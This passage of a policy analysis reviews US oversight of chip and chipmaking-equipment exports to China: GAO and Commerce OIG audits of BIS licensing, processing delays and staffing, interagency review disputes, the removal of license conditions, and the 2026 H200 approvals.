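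License conditions were again a weak point. Eleven licenses for China had required the exporter or buyer to submit technical reports, but nobody with technical expertise had reviewed the reports for compliance. Five licenses had required a post-shipment verification, and BIS had carried out none. Commerce OIG's public summary gives no total for the licenses examined, so failure rates cannot be calculated. Commerce OIG's nine recommendations included having licensing officers review the technical reports and enforcement officers track the required verifications.

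### GAO's 2008 review of the Validated End-User program

The June 2007 rule that tightened controls on military buyers also made it easier to sell to civilian ones by creating the Validated End-User program, under which BIS could approve a company in China to receive specified goods at specified sites without individual licenses. BIS approved the first five companies in October 2007. Three of them could receive chipmaking equipment or materials: Applied Materials China, Shanghai Hua Hong NEC and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), then China's most advanced chipmaker.

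The leaders of the House Committee on Foreign Affairs asked GAO to update its 2002 report and examine the change. For the new report, published in September 2008, GAO analyzed BIS's licensing data, visited all three companies and met officials of China's Ministry of Commerce. It found that Chinese factories were still about one generation behind. SMIC could make chips with features of 65 nanometers (billionths of a meter), while U.S. companies had reached 45. Most Chinese production used much older technology. However, the lag in commercial chips gave limited protection against military use because weapons generally rely on older designs.

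#### How the program worked

A company applied by listing the goods it wanted and the places where it would use them. BIS reviewed the company's ownership, licensing history and internal controls, and any intelligence about it. A committee of officials from Commerce, Defense, Energy and State then had to approve the application unanimously. Approval did not expire, but a majority of the committee could revoke it. The company had to certify that it would use the goods only for civilian purposes, keep records and agree to visits by U.S. officials.

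BIS expected the program to speed up trade and free its staff to examine less familiar buyers. The first five companies approved accounted for 18 percent of the value of licensed trade with China in 2006. But by June 2008, only one of the three companies approved for chipmaking equipment or materials had received any under the program. About 94 percent of U.S. chipmaking equipment exports to China were still shipped under licenses.

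#### Why access to the plants was the weak point

Under an ordinary license, BIS and the reviewing agencies could consider each sale before it took place. The new program replaced this with one approval of the buyer, followed by reviews every six months based on the company's own reports, export records, public data and intelligence. The reviews could show what had arrived in China and what the company said it was doing, but they were a poor substitute for visiting to see the machines. BIS had itself described visits as critical to its long-term support for the program.

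BIS approved the companies before it had agreed with China on how the visits would work. The same month, China's Ministry of Commerce prohibited companies from hosting foreign officials for export control investigations without its permission, so a company's promise to admit U.S. inspectors was no longer enough. China also asked BIS not to approve any more companies until the two governments agreed on terms.

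BIS temporarily used a classified 2004 understanding with China that covered end-use checks on licensed goods. Checks under this understanding depended on a statement from the Chinese ministry for each shipment, identifying the goods, the buyer and their use. The new program did not require these statements, so BIS had to ask the companies to obtain them voluntarily. Some suppliers continued to use their existing licenses to avoid the extra paperwork. BIS requested one visit under the 2004 understanding, but the two governments postponed it while they negotiated new terms.

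BIS also would not have been ready to carry out a visit if China had allowed one. In March 2008, BIS's export control officer in Beijing told GAO that she knew of no procedures for conducting the visits. BIS did not circulate draft procedures for choosing which companies to visit until April, and the other agencies had not approved them by September.

Ordinary licenses did not guarantee an inspection either. Between fiscal years 2002 and 2007, BIS approved 1,466 licenses for chipmaking equipment and materials for China, and 903 of them required a post-shipment verification. Commerce did not let GAO publish how many verifications had taken place. It argued that the figure would help people evade the controls, although such information had previously been public. Without the figure, readers cannot tell how much less inspection a buyer faced after moving from licenses to the new program.

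#### The dispute over GAO's recommendation

GAO recommended that Commerce suspend the program in China until it had an agreement on visits and general procedures for conducting them. Commerce disagreed, saying that the 2004 understanding already covered all export control inspections in China, that its procedures for ordinary end-use checks would also serve for these visits, and that it would tailor each visit to the company.

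GAO partly accepted the first point. Its draft title said that Commerce "Lacks the Ability" to ensure that the equipment was used as intended, while the published title says that challenges "May Limit" this ability. GAO kept the recommendation but shifted its emphasis to the paperwork that the 2004 understanding imposed on companies, which the program was supposed to spare them. This is a weaker argument for suspension than a complete lack of access.

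GAO did not change its position on procedures. The new visits were supposed to examine a company's compliance more broadly than an ordinary check on a particular item. GAO argued that the program should be suspended because BIS had removed the license requirement before it had a reliable way to find out whether companies were misusing equipment. GAO had not found that any of them had.

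## Processing license applications: legality, time and staff

In September 2024 Commerce OIG reported that BIS had acted lawfully in every approval for China that the auditors checked, all of which predated the October 2022 chip controls. The same audit criticized BIS for not addressing a gap in those controls, and in 2025 GAO found that BIS had no long-term plan for staffing its growing workload. BIS has since lost about a fifth of its employees, and exporters complain of waiting many months for a decision.

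### A clean sample of 76 approvals

Commerce OIG randomly selected 76 of 17,801 approved applications and, for each one, checked the eight steps that a licensing officer must complete.

| Step | What the auditors looked for |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Entries in CUESS for the item's description, control code, end use, quantity and unit price |
| Parties | A code from Export Enforcement for every party |
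| Classification | A match between the item's description and its code on the Commerce Control List |
| End use | A stated use consistent with how industry generally uses the item |
| End user | Any party on the government's Consolidated Screening List that could not receive the item |
| Enforcement advice | Any inconsistency between the officer's recommendation and Export Enforcement's |
| Other agencies | Referral to every agency that had to review the application |
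| Second review | Review by a senior licensing officer |

The auditors found no approval contrary to the regulations and concluded that the process was adequate to reduce the risk of inappropriate approvals. A footnote gives the margin of error as plus or minus zero percentage points, which is misleading. The usual formula depends on the share of errors in the sample, so it gives zero whenever auditors find no errors, even if they read only a few files.

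A better method is to calculate the highest error rate consistent with finding no errors in the sample. If a share *p* of all approvals was faulty, the chance that a random sample of 76 contains none of them is (1 − *p*)^76. That chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3.9 percent, so the upper limit at 95 percent confidence is about 3.9 percent, or roughly 690 licenses. At the 90 percent confidence level that Commerce OIG used, the limit is about 3.0 percent, or 530 licenses. These are upper limits, and the true number could well be zero.

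The exact limit is probably a little higher, because including extra applications for Hong Kong and for several countries meant including fewer ordinary ones for mainland China. If only 50 of the 76 were ordinary mainland applications, for example, the 95 percent limit for that group alone would be 5.8 percent. Commerce OIG did not publish the number from each group, so outsiders can't calculate the exact limit for all 17,801.

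The auditors could also find only errors that were evident from the file. A front company that was on no government list, had a real address and gave a plausible use for the goods would have passed all eight tests. Licensing officers can use other information about buyers, but BIS does not research every buyer in depth. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023* says that the unit that assembles intelligence and other material on foreign parties supplied information relevant to 629 of that year's 37,943 applications, or less than 2 percent.

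#### Lawful approvals and strict policy

An approval can be legal even if a stricter government would have refused it. Between 2018 and 2023, BIS approved 2,641 of 3,934 applications involving Chinese companies on the Entity List, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Releases Licensing Data, Says It Revoked 8 Huawei-Related Licenses This Year* (2024). The approved licenses were worth about $335 billion and the remaining applications $545 billion, so BIS approved 67 percent of the applications but only 38 percent of their value.

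In its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*, BIS has since accused the Biden administration of "rubber-stamping" applications and of granting more than 2,100 licenses for companies on the Entity List, mostly for Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. BIS reports only 16 new licenses for listed companies in the last three quarters of 2025. The accusation is consistent with Commerce OIG's findings, because the auditors tested whether officers followed the policy in force at the time, and that policy later changed. Their sample included approvals from both the first Trump administration and the Biden administration.

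Approval rates are an imperfect measure of how strict licensing is. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, points out that applying is slow and expensive, so companies rarely do it when they expect a refusal. A strict policy that companies understand could therefore produce few applications and a high approval rate.

The audit's biggest limitation is that its sample ends on September 30, 2022, before the chip controls took effect on October 7. The 76 approvals therefore do not show how officers apply the presumption of denial for advanced chips or judge whether a Chinese data center is a safe customer. The later audits did not repeat the test on approvals made under the new rules.

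### Chip technology and foreign employees

Commerce OIG did examine one part of the October 2022 rule. BIS had excluded deemed exports from the license requirement for technology and software related to advanced chips, computers and chipmaking equipment. A company in California would need a license to send controlled chip technology to an engineer in Shanghai, but could show the same technology to a Chinese engineer in its own office without a license. BIS also excluded deemed reexports, the equivalent releases in other countries.

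Under the exclusion, the engineer in California still needed a license to send the technology to China. But BIS gave up the chance to assess the engineer first, and to refuse access or attach conditions.

Commerce OIG's *Management Alert* (2023) warned BIS about this on October 4, 2023, during the licensing audit. A management alert lets auditors report a serious risk before the full audit is finished.

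#### Why the agencies chose the exclusion

BIS decided on the exclusion after deliberating with the National Security Council, and the Departments of Defense, Energy and State cleared it. The agencies argued that U.S. companies stay ahead partly by employing talented foreigners, and that the national security benefit of this outweighed the risk that some Chinese employees would illegally pass on technology. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorizes BIS's controls, gives this argument some support. Under the act, national security requires American technological leadership, and the government must keep evaluating how controls affect that leadership.

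BIS also thought companies would protect their own secrets. A leak could ruin a chip company, and an illegal export could bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison. In its comments on the 2024 audit, BIS added that companies vet employees, limit access to technology and use nondisclosure agreements. The State Department also screens visa applicants for the risk of illegal technology transfer. An employee who intends to steal technology can do so whether or not the employer has a license.

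#### What the auditors objected to

Commerce OIG objected that BIS had accepted a risk without a plan to reduce it, but did not ask BIS to reverse the decision. BIS relied partly on companies' internal controls, but senior officials told the auditors that BIS had no program to assess whether those controls worked. BIS therefore did not know how well any particular company was protecting technology, though it knew that companies had good reasons to do so.

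The alert cited three GAO reports on deemed exports. In 2002 GAO recommended that Commerce monitor whether companies, universities and agencies obeyed the security conditions in deemed-export licenses. In 2011 it reported that Commerce still had no program to do this. In 2022 GAO found that BIS had not fully assessed the risk of technology transfer at universities. A senior BIS official told Commerce OIG that BIS had carried out all but one of the recommendations from the 2002 and 2022 reports, but the auditors did not verify this.

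These earlier findings also weaken the case for requiring licenses, because they suggest that BIS would have learned who was getting access but might not have checked what happened afterward.

After the alert, BIS asked for public comments on the exclusion in its October 2023 chip rules. Most commenters supported it, saying that a license requirement would interfere with recruitment, force companies to remove experienced employees from projects, and disrupt planning. BIS kept the exclusion and cited these comments when it declined to write a plan for reducing the risk. Commerce OIG replied that the comments were mostly about whether to have the exclusion, and that BIS had not asked whether such a plan was worthwhile.

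The auditors are more persuasive on this narrower point. BIS could keep the exclusion and still ask companies to show how they control access to their most sensitive designs. It took a middle course for other technologies in a September 2024 rule, which created a general license for deemed exports of certain technology and software on condition that companies report annually, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains. Companies can hire without waiting for individual approvals, and BIS gets some information about the releases.

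However, neither the alert nor the audit identified a case in which an employee covered by the exclusion had passed technology to China. Commerce OIG showed that BIS lacked assurance that companies' controls worked, but it did not show that the controls had failed.

The 2024 audit's only recommendation was that BIS take proactive steps to reduce the risk. In its written reply, BIS promised more outreach to chip companies but did not say whether it agreed with the recommendation. It confirmed its agreement by email a week later. Commerce OIG welcomed the outreach but noted that teaching companies about the rules does not replace assessing their controls.

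Even outreach now looks less dependable. In November 2026, Powers wrote in *Mind the Gap* that the Commerce Department was stressing enforcement and engaging less with industry. In a July survey of 31 companies by the US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that trade with China, 45 percent of respondents complained of limited outreach by Commerce (Zheng 2026, *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*). BIS had also reportedly stopped most meetings of its technical advisory committees, where companies comment on planned controls.

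The same survey partly supports the agencies' original worry about recruitment. About a third of the companies reported delays in getting deemed-export licenses, which many other technologies still require. Some said delays and refusals made it harder to hire foreign nationals or staff research projects.

### More applications, almost the same number of positions

GAO reported in June 2025 that BIS had gained 182 positions since 2013, but only one was in Export Administration, which processes license applications. Another 104 went to a new office that protects U.S. communications and information technology from foreign adversaries, and 76 went to Export Enforcement.

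The table combines GAO's workload and staffing figures with a simple calculation of applications per position.

| | Fiscal 2013 | Fiscal 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| License applications processed | 24,782 | 37,943 | +53% |
| Export Administration positions | 217 | 218 (fiscal 2024) | under +1% |
| Applications per position | 114 | 174 | +52% |
| Rulings on whether a transaction needed a license | 2,222 | 3,411 | +54% |
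| Additions to the Entity List | 185 | 465 | +151% |
| Requests to classify an item | 5,577 | 3,700 | −34% |
| Reviews of which department controls an item | 1,203 | 191 | −84% |

The ratio of 174 applications per position is useful mainly for comparison over time. It does not measure a licensing officer's caseload, because many people in Export Administration write regulations or do other work, and the count of positions includes vacancies. At the end of fiscal 2024, 14 of the 218 positions were empty, which raises the ratio to about 186 applications per filled position.

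The ratio also counts every application as the same amount of work. About half of the applications BIS processed in fiscal 2023 were for items that had moved from State Department to Commerce Department control: 12,328 for military items such as aircraft parts, 6,107 for firearms and related goods, and 670 for spacecraft. The other applications numbered about 18,800, fewer than BIS's entire caseload in 2013. Most of the growth in applications therefore came from the transferred items, many of them for export to allies. Chip applications for China are a small part of the total but may each take far longer, so the ratio could overstate the growth in routine work and understate the growth in difficult work.

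#### Planning one year at a time

To determine how many staff it needs, BIS would have to estimate how often it performs each task and how long each one takes. It last did this for the whole bureau in 2016, in a study meant to guide a five-year budget strategy. The study recommended investments in staff for fiscal years 2018 through 2022, but GAO found no mention of the study in the budget requests for those years. BIS officials could not say whether anyone had used it after 2017, because the employees who worked on it had left.

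BIS told GAO that it now plans its staffing annually, as part of its budget request. Officials said that volatile budgets and reliance on extra money, such as the funds Congress provided after Russia invaded Ukraine, discouraged longer forecasts. They also said that legal limits on spending often forced them to request much less than they wanted. BIS had understandable reasons not to expect every position, but these do not explain why it could not calculate its needs.

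In March 2024 a Commerce policy office produced a document that BIS called a workload assessment. BIS said the office had used a model that forecast future demand and identified gaps in staffing. GAO asked for the underlying analysis, but BIS did not provide the model, and the material it sent did not make clear how it had arrived at the numbers.

GAO showed that BIS could not justify its staffing numbers. It recommended a long-term workforce plan, and Commerce agreed. GAO did not determine how many licensing staff BIS needed, or show that a shortage had led officers to approve applications they should have refused. Doing either would have required data on time per task, which BIS did not have.

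#### Staff losses since 2024

The staffing figures in GAO's report end before a large drop in BIS's workforce. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Commerce in July 2026 that the department had lost roughly 20 percent of its staff. That figure covers all of Commerce, which employs far more people than BIS. Warren took it from GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2026), a study of staff reductions at 11 agencies.

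BIS had a similar loss. Its head count had fallen by 101 employees, or 19 percent, since 2024, according to federal personnel data cited in *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, an April 2026 Bloomberg article published by Transport Topics. This is consistent with GAO's earlier count of 533 filled BIS positions at the end of fiscal 2024, since 101 is 19 percent of 533.

Bloomberg's reporters found from LinkedIn profiles, BIS's website and interviews that nearly a fifth of Export Administration's 218 employees had left, including the director responsible for semiconductor licensing. Some sources said at least 15 licensing officers were gone. This method is less reliable than official personnel records and may miss new hires. BIS received a 23 percent budget increase for fiscal 2026, but most of the new money was for enforcement positions.

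### How long decisions take

BIS took an average of 38 days to process an application in fiscal 2023 and 62 days in calendar year 2025. The number of applications processed fell by about 20 percent, to roughly 30,500. Zheng and Warren contrast these two years, and Warren blames BIS's current leadership for the delays.

They leave out 2024. BIS gives an average of 60 days for that year. If that figure is right, nearly all of the increase since 2023 came before 2025, under the previous administration and before most of the staff losses, so the events of 2025 cannot explain most of the slowdown. The figure comes from a single sentence in a report by the current leadership, which had an interest in the comparison. Warren was still asking for BIS's full 2024 report in July 2026.

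Applications per employee do not explain the slowdown well either. If BIS had replaced none of the people who left Export Administration, about 175 employees would have remained, and the 30,500 applications in 2025 would have come to about 174 each. That is the same ratio as in 2023, when BIS was much faster. The comparison is rough because some of the departures came in 2026. The loss of experienced specialists could still have slowed decisions, especially on chips.

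BIS attributes part of the 2025 delay to a 43-day government shutdown. Some anonymous sources in the Transport Topics article said that officials had told licensing officers to suspend all processing early in 2025, and that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, had insisted on being able to review and block nearly every license. Another person familiar with BIS's operations denied that tighter control had caused a backlog and said companies had filed 15 percent fewer applications in 2025 than in 2024. A fall in filings would help explain why BIS processed fewer applications, but not why each one took as long as before.

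#### Why exporters report much longer waits

BIS calls its 62-day average "significantly less than the 90-day statutory benchmark," but many technology companies report much longer review times. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* describes a survey of 31 exporters that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, conducted between January and March 2026. Of those who answered the question, 56 percent reported average review times of more than 180 days, and 22 percent reported averages within the 90-day limit.

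In Zheng's survey a few months later, 66 percent of companies had licenses pending for at least three months, and 31 percent had some pending for one to two years. More than half said similar applications had taken one to three months before the current administration.

Both surveys probably overstate the typical delay. CSIS sent its questionnaire through three industry associations, and companies with bad experiences had more reason to answer. About two-thirds of its respondents were in the semiconductor industry, and nearly all were large. The US-China Business Council lobbies for its members and received only about 20 answers to some questions. The two groups of 31 respondents may also overlap.

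But BIS's average processing time can obscure long delays even if it is accurate. It combines applications to export chips to China with those for firearms to Canada and aircraft parts to Japan. It also covers only applications that BIS has finished processing, so if BIS leaves its hardest cases undecided, they do not raise the average until it closes them. The backlog can therefore grow while the average stays stable.

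License applications for China were already taking longer than average before the chip controls could have had much effect. Alan Estevez, then the head of BIS, testified that they took an average of about 77 days in fiscal 2022, compared with about 40 for all applications, the South China Morning Post reported. BIS's 2025 report doesn't give a separate average for China.

| Period | Applications or companies covered | Days | Source |
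|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2022 | All applications | 40 (average) | South China Morning Post |
| Fiscal 2022 | Applications for China | 77 (average) | South China Morning Post |
| Fiscal 2023 | All applications | 38 (average) | BIS |
| 2024 | All applications | 60 (average) | BIS |
| 2025 | All applications | 62 (average) | BIS |
| First half of 2025 | Chip industry exports to allies | 76 (average) | Transport Topics |
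| Early 2026 | 20 companies with China as a main export market | 210 (median) | CSIS |
| Early 2026 | 7 other exporters | 135 (median) | CSIS |

The CSIS figures are medians of the averages companies reported, and they include applications for countries other than China. So they can't show how long a China application took, although they point in the same direction as the 2022 figures.

#### When a delay breaks the rules

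An application can be pending for more than three months without breaching the 90-day limit, because the count of days can pause, for example while the applicant answers questions. Zheng is therefore not always right to treat such an application as a breach.

Several companies told CSIS that applications for China appeared to be stuck at the final stage until BIS's leadership decided on a policy. The regulations do not pause the processing deadlines for such a wait. If the companies are right, BIS could be missing its own deadlines in some cases even though its average processing time is below 90 days. The companies were inferring the reason for the delay, and CSIS could not verify it.

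Slow decisions cause different problems from wrong approvals. A pending application keeps the goods out of China, which may suit officials who doubt the buyer. But the exporter gets no reasons and no decision to appeal, and may lose the customer. In Zheng's survey, 82 percent of companies said foreign suppliers offered comparable alternatives to the goods covered by their pending licenses. If they are right, a delay may lose an American company the sale without denying China the technology. GAO raised the same issue about chipmaking equipment in 2002.

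Neither auditor has tested how well BIS meets its deadlines for China. None of Commerce OIG's eight tests concerned time, and its sample contained only applications that BIS had already approved. GAO's 2025 report covered workload and staffing but did not measure delays. In her letter, Warren asked BIS how many applications it had received and processed, whether Kessler was personally reviewing them, and whether reduced staffing had caused the longer waits. She asked for answers by August 12, 2026. The number of applications received would show whether a backlog was building up, which the published averages do not.

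## Review by the Defense, Energy and State Departments

The Departments of Defense, Energy and State can review any license application and can appeal if BIS decides against their advice. But in June 2025 GAO reported that BIS did not give the departments ready access to all its information about foreign buyers. GAO also reported that BIS had removed conditions from licenses after the departments had agreed on them. BIS said these conditions were redundant or irrelevant.

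### How the departments settle disputes

The present system dates from Executive Order 12981, *Administration of Export Controls*, which President Clinton issued in 1995. The detailed rules are in *Part 750* of BIS's Export Administration Regulations, which covers how applications are processed.

The departments look for different risks, and each makes its own recommendation. Defense is mainly concerned with items that BIS controls for national security or regional stability reasons, and Energy with nuclear proliferation. State has a wider range of concerns, including missiles, terrorism and sanctions.

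If the departments disagree about an application, it goes to the Operating Committee, where Commerce, Defense, Energy and State each have a representative. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the CIA's nonproliferation center are nonvoting members. A Commerce civil servant chairs the committee and usually makes the decision alone, after considering the departments' recommendations. A department that disagrees with the chair can appeal to two higher bodies and finally to the President.

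| Stage | Who decides | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First look | BIS | 9 | 9 |
| Departments' review | Each department makes a recommendation | 30 | 39 |
| Operating Committee | Usually the chair alone | 14 | 53 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote of officials at assistant secretary level | 5 to appeal, 11 to decide | 69 |
| Export Administration Review Board | Majority vote of the heads of the departments | 5 to appeal, 11 to decide | 85 |
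| President | The President | 5 to appeal | 90 |

The time limits add up to 90 days, the overall limit for an application. However, BIS's web page *Operating Committee (OC)* describes the chair's 14 days as an average, which would allow some decisions to take longer than the regulation permits.

A Senate-confirmed official, or someone acting in such a post, must sign an appeal to the Advisory Committee, and the head of the department must sign any later appeal. Each appeal must cite a basis in law and regulation. These requirements make a department unlikely to appeal over a minor disagreement.

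The voting rules also favor the chair. Mi-Yong Kim, who chaired the Operating Committee from 2015 to June 2021, explained in Bass, Berry & Sims' *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee* that a tie at the Advisory Committee leaves the chair's decision in place. Four departments vote, so it takes three to overturn a decision. If Commerce supports the chair, Defense, Energy and State must all oppose the decision.

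According to Kim, about 1 percent of applications traditionally went to the Operating Committee, and departments appealed 5 to 10 percent of its decisions. At those rates, the 37,943 applications BIS processed in fiscal 2023 would have led to about 380 disputes and 19 to 38 appeals. The true numbers may have been higher, because disputes increased after BIS restricted sales to Huawei in 2019 and to SMIC in 2020. The new rules did not make clear which sales BIS should approve, and many of these cases went to the committee.

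In October 2021, Kim opposed a House proposal that, in Kim's view, would have let one department's opinion dominate. Kim said the proposal rested on a mistaken belief that Commerce routinely ignored Defense. In recent years, most of the chair's decisions had followed unanimous recommendations. When the chair went against Defense, it was because Defense's position lacked factual support or did not meet the regulatory standard for a denial.

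This was partly a defense of Kim's own decisions, and outsiders can't check the claim of unanimity because the committee meets in private. But the claim is interesting because a case reaches the committee only when the departments disagree. If Kim is right, they often settled their differences after discussing the case. GAO's findings suggest this may be because reviewers see important information for the first time at this stage.

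### What reviewers can see

BIS and the departments use four main systems to process applications and share information about them.

| System | What it contains | Can the departments use it? |
|---|---|---|
| CUESS | BIS's unclassified file on each application | At times, such as during the pandemic or long USXPORTS outages |
| USXPORTS | The application as BIS refers it, and the departments' recommendations | Yes |
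| BIS's classified SharePoint site | Background reports and other documents since 2016 | On request, if BIS approves |
| Classified email | Information BIS sends out before meetings on disputed applications | Yes |

The background reports, called Bona Fides Information Reports, assess the risk that a foreign party will misuse the goods or divert them to someone else. They are most useful when a buyer is not on any government list but may have ties to the Chinese military.

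Defense and Energy officials told GAO that only a limited number of their staff could open the SharePoint site and that getting access for more people took time. Energy officials also said they did not always know when a report existed, because BIS does not upload the reports to USXPORTS. A reviewer could search the site for every application, but this would be slow and often turn up nothing, because BIS prepares reports for only a small share of applications.

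GAO judged BIS against the federal standards for internal control. It also cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which calls for "seamless access to and sharing of export control information" among the relevant agencies. Both standards are general, but BIS has a more specific rule that requires it to send the departments "all necessary recommendations and analysis" with each application. If relevant information is missing from the electronic file, BIS must forward it on paper at the same time. A report on the buyer seems to count as relevant information, although the rule does not mention these reports or say how to handle classified ones. GAO did not address whether BIS was breaking this rule.

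BIS acknowledged that no single system held everything reviewers needed. It suggested changing CUESS so that documents BIS uploads there would also appear in USXPORTS, and creating a classified portal open to all reviewers. In its 2025 budget, BIS had requested $3.5 million for broader computer improvements, but Congress kept its funding at the 2024 level. BIS said that Defense, which owns USXPORTS, would be responsible for adding new ways to share information in it. Defense officials replied that all the agencies were supposed to use USXPORTS as their official licensing database, while BIS used it only to send out applications.

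GAO concluded that poor information sharing and limited consultation "compromise the integrity" of the departments' reviews. This is plausible, but GAO gave no example of a license that a department would have opposed if it had seen a missing report. The 1999 audit had somewhat stronger evidence of harm from poor communication, because a senior Defense official said the department might have changed its position on four licenses if it had known about the canceled checks.

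### Recommending denial to get information

Officials told GAO that they had sometimes recommended denying an application because this would start the dispute process and give them more information about the application, not necessarily because they wanted BIS to refuse the license.

The deadlines help explain this. A Defense reviewer who has doubts about a Chinese buyer but cannot find out what BIS knows has ten days to tell BIS that information is missing. Under the regulation, BIS then asks the applicant, who has no access to BIS's classified reports. The 1995 order also requires departments to answer each other's requests promptly, but only for historical information about past applications. If the reviewer does not respond within 30 days, BIS treats the silence as no objection. Recommending denial keeps the case open and sends it to a committee for which BIS circulates information by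 classified email.

Kim gives some support to this account. In some of Kim's examples of disputed cases, new information about the buyer had emerged that the departments had not reviewed.

The officials admitted that this was an inefficient way to get information and that it made applications take longer. It also makes the departments' recommendations harder to interpret, because some of Defense's recommendations to deny came from reviewers who mainly wanted to see a file. GAO did not say how often this happened.

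Some problems with the reviews come from the departments themselves. In a separate report on firearms exports, GAO recommended that State consider its other bureaus' views when deciding which Commerce license applications to review. State agreed, but had not updated GAO on its progress by April 2026.

### Seven licenses with missing conditions

A department that is worried about a sale often asks for conditions on the license instead of a denial. Reviewers told GAO that they put considerable effort into writing these conditions and considered them critical to national security. They tend to propose conditions for certain technologies going to China, or to countries that make aerospace parts for China.

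Officials from all three departments said that BIS had not consulted them before removing conditions they had recommended. Defense identified seven licenses from which it said BIS had removed at least one condition that the Operating Committee had already agreed to. The buyers were in China, India, Singapore, Ukraine and elsewhere. GAO did not say how many were in China or whether any of the licenses were for chips.

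BIS gave GAO a different account of the seven:

- It had removed conditions from three licenses because they repeated assurances the exporter had already given.
- It had removed conditions from two because they concerned goods or uses that the exporter had not requested, or did not apply to the transaction.
- It had ultimately imposed conditions on the other two.

Defense and BIS disagree about two of the licenses. BIS's statement doesn't fully resolve the disagreement, because BIS could have imposed some conditions on a license and left out others. GAO did not say which account was right. It also did not publish the wording of the conditions, so readers can't judge whether the ones BIS removed were unnecessary.

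Even if the conditions were unnecessary, BIS had changed the outcome of a formal dispute without telling the departments involved. A department has five days to appeal the chair's decision, and the regulation provides no way to reopen the case if BIS changes a condition later. Defense would have had no reason to appeal a decision that included the conditions it wanted. BIS did something similar in the 1990s with the condition on a workstation for an Israeli missile division.

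Defense officials discovered by accident that the conditions had been removed, when they looked up earlier licenses as precedents while reviewing new applications. Other removals may have gone unnoticed.

The evidence is too limited to show how common the practice is. GAO relied on interviews, written answers and agency procedures. It asked each department to corroborate the complaints and gave BIS a chance to respond, but it did not draw a sample of licenses. Defense chose the seven cases to illustrate its complaint, so they can't be used to calculate a rate. Commerce OIG used a random sample for its 2024 audit, but none of its eight tests compared the final conditions with those the departments had agreed on. An auditor could measure the problem by comparing a random sample of Operating Committee decisions with the licenses BIS issued.

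### The 2014 memorandum

BIS told GAO that the conditions it removed from the five licenses did not comply with a memorandum it had sent to the departments in November 2014. The memorandum introduced a standard statement for every license, limiting the license to the goods, uses and parties described in the application. Reviewers would no longer need to add conditions that repeated the regulations.

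BIS had good reason for this change, since a long list of prohibitions can mislead an exporter into thinking that anything not listed is allowed. Kevin Wolf, then the assistant secretary responsible for licensing policy, said the aim was to separate real limits on a sale from prohibitions that applied anyway. But Wolf told an industry committee that BIS was "not doing anything to change a policy-based condition," according to WTTL (2014), a trade newsletter. BIS might keep a redundant condition as a reminder for a high-risk export.

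Redundant conditions are not always easy to identify. Before the change took effect, the export lawyer Clif Burns wrote in Export Law Blog that he supported removing pointless conditions, but he warned that the standard ban on resale might be necessary. The general prohibitions in the regulations covered exports and reexports, but mostly did not cover a buyer who passed licensed goods to another company in the same country. Burns thought such a transfer was illegal because of the license condition.

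BIS dropped the condition from general use anyway, because it believed that a resale the exporter had not requested was already unauthorized. The standard statement supports this view, since it expressly covers transfers within a country. Still, Burns had identified a plausible purpose for the condition, which is a good reason to consult the department that proposed a condition before removing it.

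Conditions that repeat an exporter's assurances raise a similar problem. An exporter may make a promise honestly and later fail to keep it. BIS could argue that the assurance already limits what the license allows, and sometimes that would be enough. In other cases, a condition could make the duty clearer and easier to enforce. The exporter must pass the condition on in writing to the party it binds.

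Defense officials told GAO that the memorandum was outdated and confusing, and that it was unclear whether the departments had ever agreed to it. BIS said publicly in 2014 that it made the change "in coordination with our interagency partners," which does not necessarily mean that those partners agreed. According to Defense, its leaders and BIS's leaders have since agreed that the memorandum does not let BIS remove a condition without consulting the department that recommended it. State and Energy officials also said that BIS's guidance had led to misunderstandings.

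BIS said it had agreed in 2023 to stop removing conditions that were inconsistent with the memorandum and to send these cases to the dispute process instead. GAO doubted that this would be enough, because the seven licenses had already been through that process when BIS removed the conditions. More disputes would also take up staff time and delay decisions. GAO did not date the removals, so it is unclear whether any happened after the 2023 agreement.

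GAO recommended that BIS consult the departments before changing their conditions and agree with them on new written guidance. It also recommended giving reviewers access to all relevant information on each application. Commerce accepted these recommendations but told GAO in December 2025 that it did not plan to respond to them further. GAO lists them all as open.

### Conditions on chip licenses

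GAO's findings matter for chip exports because the government now allows some sales to China that it would previously have refused, and relies on safeguards to limit the risk. Under the January 2026 rule for the H200, the Chinese buyer must have export compliance procedures that include screening its customers, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026). BIS can check the results of the required laboratory tests before shipment, but customer screening must continue as long as the buyer rents out computing power.

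Exporters certify many of these safeguards in their applications. If Defense asked BIS to make one of them a license condition, BIS could call the condition redundant, as it did for three of the seven licenses. For example, an exporter might state that a Shanghai cloud company will refuse military customers, and Defense might want a condition that requires the company to refuse them and report any attempt they make to rent the chips. BIS could reasonably say that the refusal requirement repeats the exporter's assurance, but the reporting requirement would be new. If BIS deleted the whole condition without consulting Defense, it would lose a way to learn about suspicious customers.

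There is no public evidence that BIS has removed a condition from an H200 license. But removing one could have larger consequences now than when GAO did its audit, because BIS approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to a House committee cited in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

There are also signs that BIS has been giving less weight to the departments' objections. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Under Secretary Kessler had pressed BIS staff to speed up H200 approvals. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that two of them said he had told staff to approve some exports over other departments' objections.

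The chair of the Operating Committee can lawfully approve a license over a department's objection, and the department can then appeal. But Kim describes the chair as a neutral decision-maker who applies the rules independently of politics, and Transport Topics notes that the regulations give the under secretary no defined role in licensing except in settling appeals. An order from Kessler to approve a disputed sale would be hard to reconcile with the chair's independence if it replaced the chair's own judgment. Stanciuc does not say whether the disputed H200 applications went to the committee or whether any department appealed.

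## Selecting shipments and carrying out end-use checks

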